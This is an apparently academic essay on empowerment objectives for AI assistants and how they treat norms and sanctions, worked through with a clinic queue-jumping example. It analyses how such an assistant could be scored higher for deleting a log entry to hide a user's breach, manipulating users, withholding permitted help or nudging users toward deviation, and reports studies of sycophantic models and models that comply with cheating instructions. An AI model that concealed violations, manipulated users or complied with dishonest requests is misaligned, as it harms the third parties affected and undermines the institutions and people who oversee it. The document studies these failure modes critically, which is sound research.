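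For norms, the comparison reverses. If the patient picks every action at random, her score (the mutual information between her actions and the outcome) is 2 bits for one visit, 3.5 for two and 4.625 for three. Without the option of pushing in, it is 1.585, 3.17 and 4.755. From the third visit on, having the forbidden option lowers the score, as the defence implies, but only because the calculation assumes that she pushes in at random on a quarter of her visits. This gives a 44% chance that the clinic has banned her before the third visit.

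### The states she is likely to end up in

A punishment can also lower the score when the assistant scores each state by capacity and adds up the scores of the states she is expected to reach. Ji and colleagues define such a sum for an agent acting on its own behalf, adding the capacity of each state the agent is expected to visit and discounting later states. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives an assistant an objective of the same form, but uses its own measure of people's power instead of capacity.

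Suppose the assistant adds the patient's one-step empowerment now to her one-step empowerment at the second visit, and let p be the chance that she pushes in on the first. If the assistant opens the option, she has 2 bits now. Later she has 2 bits if she behaved and none if she is at home under a ban. The expected total is

2 + 2(1 − p) = 4 − 2p.

If the assistant closes the option, she has log₂ 3 bits each time, or 3.17 in total. Opening it scores higher if p is below 2 − log₂ 3, about 0.415. An assistant that expected her to push in 30% of the time would open the option, because that scores 3.4 rather than 3.17, and accept a 30% risk that the clinic would ban her.

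The threshold depends on how much the punishment takes away. The table varies how many outcomes are still open to her at the second visit after pushing in on the first.

| Outcomes left after the offence | Two-step empowerment with the option open | Chance of offending above which closing it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no loss) | 4.00 bits | never |
| 3 | 3.91 bits | never |
| 2 | 3.81 bits | 0.83 |
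| 1 (complete ban) | 3.70 bits | 0.415 |

If the other patients' anger takes away only one of her four later possibilities, this assistant will make the option available even to someone who is certain to use it.

A longer sum is much stricter. Let the visits go on indefinitely with a discount γ, and let the patient push in with probability p on each visit until the clinic bans her for good. Opening the option then scores 2/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and closing it scores 1.585/(1 − γ). Opening wins only if

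p < 0.262 × (1 − γ)/γ.

With γ at 0.9 the threshold is 2.9%, and with γ at 0.99 it is about 0.26%. An assistant that gives weight to the distant future therefore provides real protection against permanent exclusion. Heitzig and Potham expect their own objective to behave similarly, with a stricter threshold for the means to harm others.

However, the sum penalises any loss of later options, whether or not a norm is involved. Another reader of Cannell's essay mentioned tourists who board a submarine and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree in protest, all of whom give up options on purpose because they want to commit themselves. Cannell replied that the submarine tourists exchange money for an experience to share with others, which is one kind of empowerment for another. The protester is a harder case for him because she may break a norm, expect the sanction and think the protest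 worth it, while the assistant's sum counts only her inability to move.

The problem of Monday's brainwashing also arises here, through p. The assistant gets its highest possible score, 4 bits, by opening the option and making sure the patient never uses it. It could do this by telling her honestly about the ban, but frightening her or altering her character would give the same score.

### Timing, witnesses and detection

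A punishment can lower the score only if it arrives before the calculation ends. If the clinic reviewed its records once a year and banned offenders then, a calculation over two visits in the same month would still give 4 bits. The length of the horizon can also change how an assistant behaves. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which an assistant with a short planning horizon blocked a simulated leader's way into a narrow tunnel, although there was a high reward at the far end. With a longer horizon, the assistant moved out of the way.

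A horizon can also be too long. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with 100 steps may be able to reach every square of its grid from every other square, so every position has the same empowerment and the measure can't rank them. Punishments that people recover from would likewise not affect the score. A one-month ban makes no difference to where the patient could be in ten years, unless the model includes a record of it. The horizon must therefore be longer than the delay before the punishment and shorter than the time it takes to recover from it, and both periods vary between punishments.

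*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) adds up capacities over several horizons, with less weight on the longer ones, instead of choosing a single horizon. This would register both quick and slow punishments. But each capacity is calculated from the same starting point, so the forbidden option still raises every term. If horizons of one and two visits have equal weight, the patient scores 5.70 bits with the option and 4.75 without it.

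The model must also include other people's reactions. If it treats the other patients as objects that don't react, the two-visit score is 4 bits however angry they would be. A formal ban is fairly easy to model, since the clinic writes it down. Informal sanctions are harder, because gossip reaches people who weren't there and the punishment may be not getting an invitation. Cannell argues that a powerful AI would need a good model of people anyway to plan anything at all. That is reasonable for the systems he has in mind, but the defence then depends on a much richer model than the grids of the published experiments contain.

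Finally, the assistant needs an accurate estimate of the chance of detection. Let q be the probability that the clinic identifies the offender. The two-visit sum becomes 4 − 2pq, and closing the option gives a higher sum only if p is greater than 0.415/q. If q is below 0.415, the assistant opens the option even for a patient who is certain to push in. Suppose a patient would push in 60% of the time and the clinic catches 90% of offenders, but the assistant believes it catches 20%. The assistant opens the option because it expects 3.76 bits, but the true figure is 2.92, and closing the option would have given 3.17.

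Plain capacity over two visits also depends on the chance of detection. The rule for combining channels with separate outputs gives the patient an effective number of outcomes of 12 + 4¹⁻ᵠ, where the exponent is the probability of not being caught. This number falls from 16 when nobody is caught to 13 when everybody is. With a 50% chance of being caught, it is 14, which gives a capacity of 3.81 bits.

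An assistant may be able to change the chance of detection as well as estimate it. If the patient has a 50% chance of pushing in, the sum is 3 bits when the clinic always catches her, 3.17 when the assistant stops her from pushing in, and 4 when the assistant hides what she did. The assistant therefore scores highest by hiding the violation. A later punishment gives it a reason to keep her from being punished, which it can do without keeping her from breaking the norm.

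### Punishments that leave her options intact

Some sanctions take away no options, so they do not lower the score however long the horizon is. Suppose nobody notices the patient pushing in, but she is ashamed and sleeps badly for a week. At the second visit she has the same four actions as before. Her two-step empowerment is 4 bits, and so is the assistant's sum, whatever the value of p. Physical pain is also left out, so a beating that heals before the next appointment does not lower her empowerment.

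A defender could answer that shame does limit people's lives, because someone who can't face the receptionist can no longer use the clinic in practice. Capacity would not change, since she is still physically able to go back. Effective empowerment might fall, because it depends on what she actually does, but the fall would reflect only the visits she no longer makes, not how she feels about them. If she made herself go back and behaved exactly as before, her guilt would not affect the score.

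Her score also leaves out the people she pushed past, unless they do something about it. One of them may have been seriously ill and seen the doctor an hour later because of her. If that patient never complains and nobody else finds out, the patient who pushed in keeps all her options, and her score is the same as if she had harmed no one.

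## Would a norm-blind assistant push its user toward costly transgressions?

### Making an option available is not recommending it

An assistant that maximises the patient's channel capacity gets credit when she becomes able to jump the queue. It gets no further credit if she does jump it, so persuading her to would not raise its score. If such an assistant leads people to break norms, the cause must be something other than the definition of empowerment itself.

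Published claims about norms are also weaker than the charge. Heitzig and Potham write that a simple robot based on channel capacity "would instead ignore norms", which is different from urging someone to break them. They offer this as a hypothesis, without formal analysis. No published experiment appears to have measured how often users of an empowerment-maximising assistant break a norm when given the chance.

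Keeping an option available does let the user take it by mistake. Suppose the patient means to wait on every visit, but on 4% of visits she slips and does one of her four actions at random. She will then push in by accident on 1% of visits. Capacity does not account for such slips. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant maximising it would offer as many options as possible and would have no reason to ask for confirmation. Their own robot would offer fewer options to people who choose unreliably, and would sometimes check an instruction before acting on it. With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula implies that it would ask for confirmation once.

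Apart from accidents, the formulas suggest four ways an assistant might steer someone towards a norm violation, or at least make one more likely: misdirected effort, withheld help, a preference for unpredictable people, and concealment. The clinic cases below are invented examples, and their calculations do not come from the published papers.

### Misdirected effort

An assistant has limited time, so which options it makes available to a person depends on the effort they take to provide as well as on the score. In Du and colleagues' weighted reward, this effort would naturally go into the term for general requirements, and c is again the weight on empowerment.

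Suppose the patient can now only wait or leave, so her capacity is 1 bit. A rope blocks the way to the desk, and the assistant can unhook it at a cost of 0.05. It can also arrange for her to rebook through a long phone call, at a cost of 0.45. Either option alone would raise her capacity to log₂ 3, a gain of 0.585 bits. Let c be 1.

| What the assistant does | Gain in capacity | Cost | Net score |
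|---|---|---|---|
| Unhooks the rope | 0.585 | 0.05 | 0.535 |
| Makes the call | 0.585 | 0.45 | 0.135 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

The assistant unhooks the rope and does not make the call. It would have made the call if the rope had been out of its reach. Unhooking the rope, which is forbidden, adds a third option worth 0.585 bits. The permitted call would then add a fourth worth only 0.415 bits, which is less than the call costs.

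Any measure that gives the two options equal credit can produce this result, including the count of end states under random actions. But in this example, crowding out happens only in a fairly narrow range, when c is between about 0.77 and 1.08. Below that range the call is never worth making, and above it the assistant does both. Designers choose c by trial and error. For *Lunar Lander*, Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the one that performed best in simulation. Such a search would avoid the bad range only by luck, since landing a spacecraft involves no forbidden routes.

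A more important limit is that most norms aren't enforced by physical barriers. Anyone can walk to the front of a queue, and usually only the other patients' anger prevents it. The assistant's count of the user's options already includes pushing in, so it gains nothing by clearing the way. Misdirected effort is a danger mainly where a physical barrier backs up the norm and the assistant can remove it, as with a locked medicine cabinet or the password to a colleague's files. Even then, the help may be wasted without leading to a breach, as when a patient who would never push in loses her chance to rebook.

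### Withheld help

When no barrier enforces a norm, the forbidden route is already open, so opening a permitted one can seem unnecessary. In the door example from Du and colleagues, the robot leaves door D shut because it leads to the same place as door C. The calculation doesn't include whether a person could go through C without disgrace.

A patient with a bad hip who cannot stand in line for an hour can either push in or go home. The assistant could bring her a chair so that she could wait her turn sitting down. If the model's only outcome variable is whether she sees the doctor today, she can already bring about either outcome, so her capacity is 1 bit. The chair adds nothing to it, and the assistant won't fetch the chair if there is any penalty for doing so. If pushing in were physically impossible, the chair would raise her capacity from zero to 1 bit.

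Of the outcomes that plain capacity can lead to, this comes closest to pushing the user toward a transgression. The assistant never suggests that she break a norm, but it leaves her to choose between breaking one and going without treatment, when it could easily have spared her that choice.

The problem arises only if the model describes the world coarsely and the forbidden route is reliable. If the model also records whether the other patients are angry, sitting in the queue and pushing in count as different outcomes, and the chair raises her capacity from 1 bit to 1.585. If a porter sends home half of the people who push in, her capacity without the chair is only 0.322 bits, by the standard formula for a channel with one certain input and one noisy one, and the chair adds 0.678. The assistant therefore takes account of a porter who physically enforces the norm, but not of the shame that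 stops most people from pushing in.

The variance proxy does worse because it penalizes the chair. With one coordinate per outcome and random actions, adding the chair lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.444, because two of the patient's three actions now lead to the doctor and the outcomes are less evenly spread. Effective empowerment does better if she respects the norm. A patient who goes home every time scores zero, and if the chair persuades her to stay on 90% of visits, she scores 0.469 bits. But if it persuades her to stay on every visit, her score returns to zero.

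### Predictable people

That odd result arises because predictable actions carry little information, and people who keep a norm are predictable. Here the score rewards breaking the norm, not just being able to break it. A patient who waits in line on every visit scores zero. If an assistant could get her to push in on one visit in ten, she would score 0.469 bits, and if it could get her to do so on half her visits, she would score 1 bit.

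The assistant's incentive to encourage breaches is strongest where people keep the norm best. Going from no breaches to a breach on 1% of visits adds 0.081 bits to the score, while going from 49% to 50% adds 0.0003. The threat of a permanent ban restrains an assistant whose score is capacity added up over many visits, but it doesn't restrain this one, because a patient who always waits and a patient whom the clinic has banned are equally predictable and both score zero from then on.

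Still, an action does not score higher for being a breach. Rebooking on one visit in ten would also score 0.469 bits. An assistant would do best to encourage whichever departure from routine was easiest to bring about, and sanctions make breaches hard. The danger is greatest where a person has few permitted ways to vary their behavior, for example in a job with one accepted way of doing each task.

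Commitments raise a similar difficulty. In its discussion of safety risks, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions a family who decide to have a child and so have fewer places to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that would obstruct that decision. The paper discusses the family's lost options, but new parents also become more predictable, which would further reduce their effective empowerment.

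The assistant also has to discover a way to change what people do. In the paper's method, it learns by trial and error while interacting with the person. If it can only move blocks or carry onions, it has few ways to disrupt anyone's habits, but an assistant that gives advice has many more.

### A rule that finishes the predictable part

The code-writing assistant that Ellis and colleagues built is the best available test of this worry, since effective empowerment underlies its training. For each training example, the procedure cuts a finished program at a random point. The assistant then learns to write the next i* tokens (short chunks of text) and stop, where

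i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η.

Here π̂ is the probability that a language model assigns to the stretch, and η is a limit that the designer sets. The left-hand side measures in bits how surprising the whole stretch is, so the rule takes the longest stretch with a probability above 2^(−η). In the simulated tests η was 0.32, which requires a probability above about 80%. In the user study it was 4, which lowers the minimum to about 6%.

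The link to empowerment is an inequality:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token).

The next text a person types cannot carry more information about the rest of the program than there was uncertainty about that text beforehand. Text that a model can predict with confidence therefore has low effective empowerment, and the person gives up little control by letting the assistant write it. Ellis and colleagues estimate this uncertainty from a single sample, the text that actually came next, and call the estimate a rough approximation.

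This rule allows deviation but does not encourage it. When the predictable text runs out, control returns to the writer, who may continue conventionally or not. The assistant cannot improve its score by making people erratic, because its training text is fixed in advance. The incentive to unsettle people arises when an assistant learns from how they respond to it, which this training procedure does not involve.

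If anything, the rule favours habit, because accepting the usual continuation is easier than writing a different one. Ellis and colleagues expect the approach could extend to assistants that infer when a person's action is predictable and take it for them. Such an assistant at the clinic might have η set to 0.32 and a good estimate of the patient's habits. If she waits on 97% of visits, waiting has a surprise of 0.044 bits, so the assistant joins the queue for her. If she divides her visits evenly among waiting, rebooking and leaving, each option has a surprise of 1.585 bits, so the assistant leaves the decision to her.

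An assistant of this kind would support norms that people already keep, but it would also help users break a norm when breaking it had become routine. In an office where everyone adds an hour to the timesheet, the assistant would fill in the extra hour because that is the predictable entry. In a plain-language summary for a 2026 conference, Ellis and colleagues describe training an assistant on text that "it is confident every human would write". That criterion suits routine code better than timesheets, where the predictable entry may break a norm. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the training programs, attempting one solution to each of 4,138 questions from the competition site Codeforces, so the assistant learned a model's habits rather than people's.

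In the user study, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random and hidden from the researchers. Both assistants used the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The comparison version had no extra training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. When asked which assistant they would enjoy more in practice, 14 of the 18 participants (78%) chose the empowerment assistant. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

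Participants accepted 8.08% of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, against 6.18% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31% but still a low rate. They also deleted 26% fewer characters from the suggestions they accepted. Sixty-one per cent thought its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the other, and they were roughly half as long. Participants evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped sooner. The study cannot separate the benefit of stopping at the right place from the benefit of brevity, and it does not report whether participants wrote more varied programs. It therefore supports the rule as a way of helping programmers, but the argument that the rule doesn't encourage deviation rests on how the training works.

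### Concealment

In the two-visit sum, the assistant did best by hiding the patient's breach. The same incentive applies when the breach has already happened. Suppose the patient has pushed in, and the receptionist will read the day's log this evening and ban her. She would then have no choices (zero bits) at the next visit. If the assistant deletes the entry, she will have her usual 2 bits. If it instead helps her apologise, and the clinic forgives four in five people who do, she will have 1.6 bits on average. The assistant deletes the entry unless doing so reduces her choices in other ways by at least 0.4 bits more than apologising would.

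The assistant here is scored on capacity at later visits. Capacity calculated over several steps can also reward hiding a violation if the last step comes after the sanction. Hiding is rewarded only if the sanction removes options, so guilt alone gives the assistant no reason to delete the log.

An assistant that gives more weight to the future has a stronger reason to cover up a breach. If the patient would return indefinitely and behave herself from now on, her clean record is worth 18 bits with a discount factor of 0.9 and 198 bits with a factor of 0.99. The same long horizon also gives the assistant a reason to prevent breaches.

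Hiding a past breach pushes a person into a new one only if she comes to rely on the concealment. Suppose a patient values seeing the doctor at once at 1 and would lose 2 if banned for jumping the queue. If she expects the clinic to catch her 90% of the time, her expected loss is 1.8 and she waits. If the assistant's help lowers the risk to 20%, her expected loss is 0.4 and she jumps the queue, even though the assistant gave her no advice about it.

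### How people behave with flattering and obedient assistants

Most of these mechanisms do harm only if people respond to what the assistant does. Two sets of experiments show how people respond to assistants that approve of their conduct or do dishonest work for them. Those assistants were not trained on empowerment, so the experiments cannot show that an empowerment objective would make an assistant flatter its user or cheat.

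Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with and flatter their users. They found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do 49% more often, on average, than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing problematic actions such as deception and forgery.

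Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested the effect of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model, over eight turns of live chat. Participants who read sycophantic replies about the imagined quarrels felt 62% and 43% more in the right in the two experiments, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. Those who discussed real conflicts with the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human significantly changed either result. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and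 were more inclined to use them again.

These results measure intentions, not behaviour. In the imagined quarrels, the study compared sycophantic replies with replies that told people they were wrong, not with no advice at all. The conflicts had also already happened, so the results are most relevant to what people do after a breach. They suggest that a single conversation with an assistant can weaken the wish to make amends. In an exploratory analysis, an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may help explain the effect.

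An assistant maximising channel capacity would gain nothing from this kind of flattery, because the patient's capacity is the same whether or not she feels in the right. An assistant maximising effective empowerment would gain if flattery loosened a habit that had made her predictable. The experiments show that a talking assistant can do this to some extent, but not that any training objective would lead it to do so.

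The evidence on dishonesty concerns breaches that people had yet to commit. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test in which participants roll a die in private, report the number, and receive that many US cents, so they can earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled. In one experiment, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine do it, and the researchers varied how people instructed the machine. The honesty figures in the table come from the paper, and the number of choices follows from the experiment's design.

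| How participants reported | Choices open to them | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves, one roll at a time | 6¹⁰, about 60 million | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each face of the die | 6⁶, or 46,656 | about 75% |
| By choosing a set of examples to train the machine | 3 | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | 7 | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did. Cheating was possible in every condition, and no machine recommended it. Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by the moral discomfort of cheating. People who set a dial towards profit do not have to tell the machine to lie, so they can avoid seeing themselves as liars. A patient who told an assistant to get her in as early as possible, without asking how, would be in much the same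 position.

The table gives mixed support to the charge against norm-blind assistants. It shows that people will commit many more breaches when a system makes a breach feel less like their own act, even if nobody urges them to. But an assistant that only counted its user's options would favor roll-by-roll reporting, which offers by far the most choices and also produced the most honest reports. Honesty depended on how plainly people had to state the lie, which none of the empowerment formulas measures.

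The same researchers also compared human and machine agents. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model to carry out. People did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans, but the machines usually complied. When the instructions called for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied in 79% of cases, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages may be out of date.

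Many norm violations need a helper, and a reluctant helper can stop them. An assistant whose objective is plain capacity has no reason to be reluctant, since refusing to report a false six would remove one of the outcomes its user can bring about. Köbis and colleagues reduced compliance with dishonest requests by adding warnings to the instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. They note that such bans are also the hardest remedy to use widely, because someone has to write a separate one for each task.

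## Can sanctions be entered as a price on actions?

Most of these faults arise because channel capacity has no term for the cost of an action. A designer who wants to account for sanctions can either remove punished actions from the set of available actions or keep them and assign each a cost. None of the clinic figures below comes from a published paper.

### Striking actions off the list

If pushing in does not count, the patient has three outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, the same as if a turnstile at the desk prevented it. This change fixes two of the faults described earlier. The assistant makes the phone call instead of unhooking the rope, and it has a reason to fetch a chair for the patient with the bad hip.

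*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) defines the closest published concept, "feasible empowerment." The paper assigns each action a cost and the agent a starting budget, then calculates capacity over only the action sequences whose total cost fits within the budget. The costs are resources in a small simulated world that does not include punishment.

Applied to sanctions, this rule counts a history in full if its total cost is within the budget and excludes it otherwise. Suppose pushing in has a cost of 1, the clinic bans nobody, and the calculation covers two visits. With a budget of 1, the patient may push in once, so 15 of her 16 possible histories count and her empowerment is 3.91 bits. With a budget of 0.9, she may not push in at all, so only nine histories count and her empowerment is 3.17 bits.

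Deleting actions from a fixed list has the same defect, because it treats mild disapproval as if it made an action impossible. Deleting everything that anyone disapproves of will remove much of ordinary life, while deleting only what people punish severely will leave every milder violation counted in full.

Deleting norm-violating actions also removes some that most people would excuse. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the norm at issue in the clinic. They analysed 301 people's judgements about cutting in line at a deli, at airport security or outside a bathroom, across 25 short scenarios. In one, a customer had dropped his soup spoon and needed another. The researchers expected most people to let him go to the front, and to let someone who wanted a glass of tap water do the same, but not someone buying a soda, even if the soda took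 no longer. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a version with 403 participants, in which one customer is diabetic and urgently needs sugar.

Awad and colleagues warn that fixed constraints will err in unusual cases like these. For a patient with chest pains, the error could be serious. If an assistant has deleted pushing in from the patient's possible actions, it has no reason to clear her way to the desk, and its objective doesn't penalize blocking her way when that is convenient. The designer could add an exception for emergencies, but the soda and tap water cases suggest that many other exceptions would be needed.

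### A budget for sanctions

Engineers have long had to deal with signals that cost something to send. Their standard tool is the *capacity-cost function*, which *Single-Letter Characterization of Epsilon-Capacity for Mixed Memoryless Channels* (2014) notes is also known as the capacity-expense function. It is the highest mutual information attainable when the expected cost stays within a budget B:

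C(B) = max I(A; S), over all distributions on actions with E[c(A)] ≤ B,

where c(A) is the cost of the action. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, apply this function to empowerment, with the cost measured in joules of energy.

Replace the joules with sanctions, and let pushing in cost 1 and everything else nothing. The expected cost is then just the probability p that the patient pushes in. She does best to spread the remaining probability evenly over the three permitted actions, which gives H(p) + (1 − p) log₂ 3. Here H(p) is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty in bits about whether an event of probability p will happen. The total rises until p reaches 1/4, so up to that point she uses the whole budget:

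C(B) = H(B) + (1 − B) log₂ 3, for B between 0 and 1/4.

Beyond 1/4 the budget makes no difference and she has her full 2 bits.

| Budget B | C(B) | Gain over deletion | Gain per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.585 bits | 0 | n/a |
| 0.001 | 1.595 bits | 0.010 | 9.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.650 bits | 0.065 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.895 bits | 0.310 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.000 bits | 0.415 | 1.7 |

A patient who pushes in on 1% of visits and otherwise chooses evenly also has an effective empowerment of 1.650 bits, because a patient with a budget of 0.01 would maximise her score by choosing this way.

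The last column shows that the smallest budgets buy the most. The slope of the curve is

dC/dB = log₂((1 − B) / 3B),

which is about 5 bits per unit at B = 0.01 and 8.4 at B = 0.001, and grows without limit as B approaches zero. So the first trace of tolerated transgression is the most valuable. A designer who allowed a tiny budget merely to avoid an absolute ban would be giving the assistant its strongest incentive, per unit of sanction, to make the breach possible.

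*A Generalized Typicality for Abstract Alphabets* (2014) proves that the capacity-cost function is concave, which is why returns diminish. The slope at zero is infinite because pushing in has an outcome that no permitted action can produce, and a rare but unmistakable signal carries a lot of information for its cost. Concavity alone doesn't make the slope infinite. If a mistake at the desk put one waiting patient in a thousand in the same state as a queue-jumper, the slope at zero would be log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits per unit. If pushing in and waiting have the same outcomes in the model, the slope is zero.

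Since the budget limits only the average cost, it allows a breach that carries a harsh sanction as long as the breach is rare enough. If pushing in cost 10 instead of 1, a budget of 0.01 would allow it on one visit in a thousand, and the patient would have 1.595 bits. A budget can shrink the credit for a forbidden option to almost nothing, but it can't make the credit negative, since she can always choose not to take the action.

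Takahashi and Hayashi also consider dividing information by cost, to get bits per joule. In the clinic, the equivalent ratio of bits to sanction is infinite, because the patient gets 1.585 bits without any sanction. The ratio stays finite when every signal has a positive cost, as in *Capacity of Additive-Noise Sticky Channels* (2026), where each signal is a positive integer and its cost equals its value. Takahashi and Hayashi warn about zero-cost actions such as waiting, and recommend treating the whole curve and its slope as the main result. This advice suits sanctions because a single point on the curve doesn't show how sharply the score responds near zero.

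The method extends to long sequences of actions. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, study an agent that sends messages to an onlooker through its actions while also earning a reward. They show how to calculate the capacity of the channel from actions to states when the agent's average reward must stay above a floor, and prove that this capacity, too, is a concave function of the floor. In a simulated ball-catching game with no noise, their system sent 0.2 bits per action without error while its reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5. The paper studies communication rather than assistance, but a sanction could enter the calculation as a negative reward.

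A reward floor would also handle emergencies better than a budget for sanctions, because the benefit of seeing a doctor at once could offset the other patients' anger. But to use it, the assistant would have to know how much being seen at once is worth to her, and its objective would no longer be goal-agnostic.

### A discount on each option

Instead of capping the expected cost, a designer can subtract it. The patient's score is then the maximum of

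I(A; S) − λ E[c(A)],

where λ is the number of bits charged per unit of sanction. In a deterministic world where each action has its own outcome, the mutual information is just the entropy of her choice, and the maximum has a simple form. Write wₐ for 2^(−λcₐ), where cₐ is the cost of action a, and Z for the sum of these weights over all actions. If she takes action a with probability pₐ, her score is

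log₂ Z − Σ pₐ log₂(pₐ Z / wₐ).

The sum on the right is never negative, and is zero when each pₐ equals wₐ/Z. The best she can do is therefore

log₂ Z = log₂ Σ 2^(−λcₐ).

This counts the patient's options as before, but gives less weight to those with larger sanctions. A free action counts as 1 and an action with a 1-bit sanction counts as one half. If pushing in carries a 3-bit sanction, it counts as one eighth, and the patient has log₂ 3.125, or 1.644 bits. A 0.1-bit sanction, such as a raised eyebrow, would leave her with 1.976 bits, while a 10-bit sanction would leave her within 0.001 bits of what she would have if the action were deleted.

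The budget and the discount are closely related. *Phase Transitions of the Additive Uniform Noise Channel* (2025) imposes a cost limit through this kind of multiplier, λ, which is the slope of the capacity-cost curve at the corresponding budget. A charge of 3 bits corresponds to a budget of 0.04. At that budget the patient has 1.764 bits, and subtracting 3 × 0.04 leaves 1.644. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a logarithm of this general form in empowerment research, though not to price sanctions.

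When several actions lead to the same outcome, only the one with the lowest penalty counts. This fixes the problem in the case of the patient with the bad hip, even if the model records only whether she sees the doctor. Without a chair, she can see him only by pushing in, so her score is log₂ 1.125, or 0.17 bits. A chair lets her see him without offending anyone, which raises her score to 1 bit. The chair is therefore worth 0.83 bits, whereas plain capacity gave it no value.

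The discount works less well with the rope. At the earlier costs of 0.05 for the rope and 0.45 for the phone call, and with a 3-bit sanction on pushing in, the call alone has a net score of 0.135 and the rope alone 0.037, so the rope no longer displaces the permitted option. But doing both scores 0.144, so the assistant makes the call and also unhooks the rope. The sanction reduces the credit for a forbidden option without eliminating it, so the assistant will still enable that option if the cost of doing so is low enough. Here, it leaves the rope in place only if the sanction exceeds about 3.24 bits.

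Small credits also add up. Suppose the patient cannot push in but can insult the receptionist in 24 distinguishable ways, each with a 3-bit sanction. Together the insults count as much as three options with no sanction, and her score rises to log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, which is more than she had when pushing in carried no penalty. A budget is much less vulnerable to this because it limits all breaches together. With B at 0.01, her score with the 24 insults is 1.696 bits.

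Still, entering sanctions as a price can account for guilt and pain that leave the patient's options intact, which a longer horizon could not do. The formula handles emergencies only partly. If the other patients wave her through, the sanction disappears and pushing in counts in full. If they don't know that she is ill and are furious, pushing in counts one eighth as much, however badly she needs the doctor, because the formula has no term for how much she would benefit.

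The problem of concealment also remains. When the clinic catches only some offenders, the natural price is the expected sanction, which is the severity multiplied by the chance of being caught. An assistant that cut this chance from 100% to 20% would reduce a 3-bit sanction to 0.6 bits and raise the patient's score from 1.644 to 1.872. A designer could prevent this by applying the same price whether or not the breach is detected, but the price would then no longer measure the sanction the patient can expect.

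### How many bits is a rebuke worth?

No theorem determines the value of λ. Published work on empowerment with costs deals mostly with physical effort, and even there the form of the limit is chosen partly for convenience. Salge and colleagues need a limit when actions vary continuously, because an agent with unlimited force and perfect precision would have infinite capacity. They cap the average squared size of the action because this makes the problem tractable, and say that other constraints would probably suit a real robot better. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses a power constraint.

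Changing the limit can change which situation scores higher. Salge and colleagues calculated the empowerment of a motor-driven pendulum at every angle and speed. Hanging straight down scored poorly under a tight power limit. Under a looser limit, empowerment had a new peak around the hanging position, and a pendulum controlled to increase its empowerment could stay there instead of swinging upright.

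Sanctions can cause the same kind of reversal. Suppose one clinic offers a patient three permitted options and no forbidden ones, and another offers two permitted options and three forbidden ones. If each breach carries a 1-bit sanction, the second clinic scores 1.807 bits and the first scores 1.585. If the sanction is 3 bits, the second clinic's score falls to 1.248, below the first. The ranking reverses at a sanction of log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. An assistant choosing where to book the patient's appointment would therefore base its decision on the size of the sanction, which someone had to make up.

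The designer can at least work out what a given number implies. A 3-bit sanction means that eight such options are together worth one permitted option, and that the score-maximising patient would push in one eighth as often as she took each permitted action, or on 4% of visits against 32%. If real people chose this way and were otherwise indifferent between the outcomes, the designer could infer the ratio from their behaviour. They are not indifferent, so estimating it from behaviour is a harder problem, which belongs with the question of what an assistant can learn about sanctions.

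The rate should also differ between people. Suppose the clinic fines queue-jumpers $100, and one patient earns $1,000 a day while another earns $50. If the assistant converts the fine at 0.01 bits per dollar, it counts as 1 bit for both patients, and each scores 1.807 bits. Yet the fine takes a tenth of a day's income from the rich patient and two days' income from the poor one, who may have to go without food to pay it. If the assistant instead uses 1 bit per day of lost income, the rich patient scores 1.976 bits and the poor patient 1.700. This seems more accurate, since the rich patient can jump the queue and pay the fine with little hardship.

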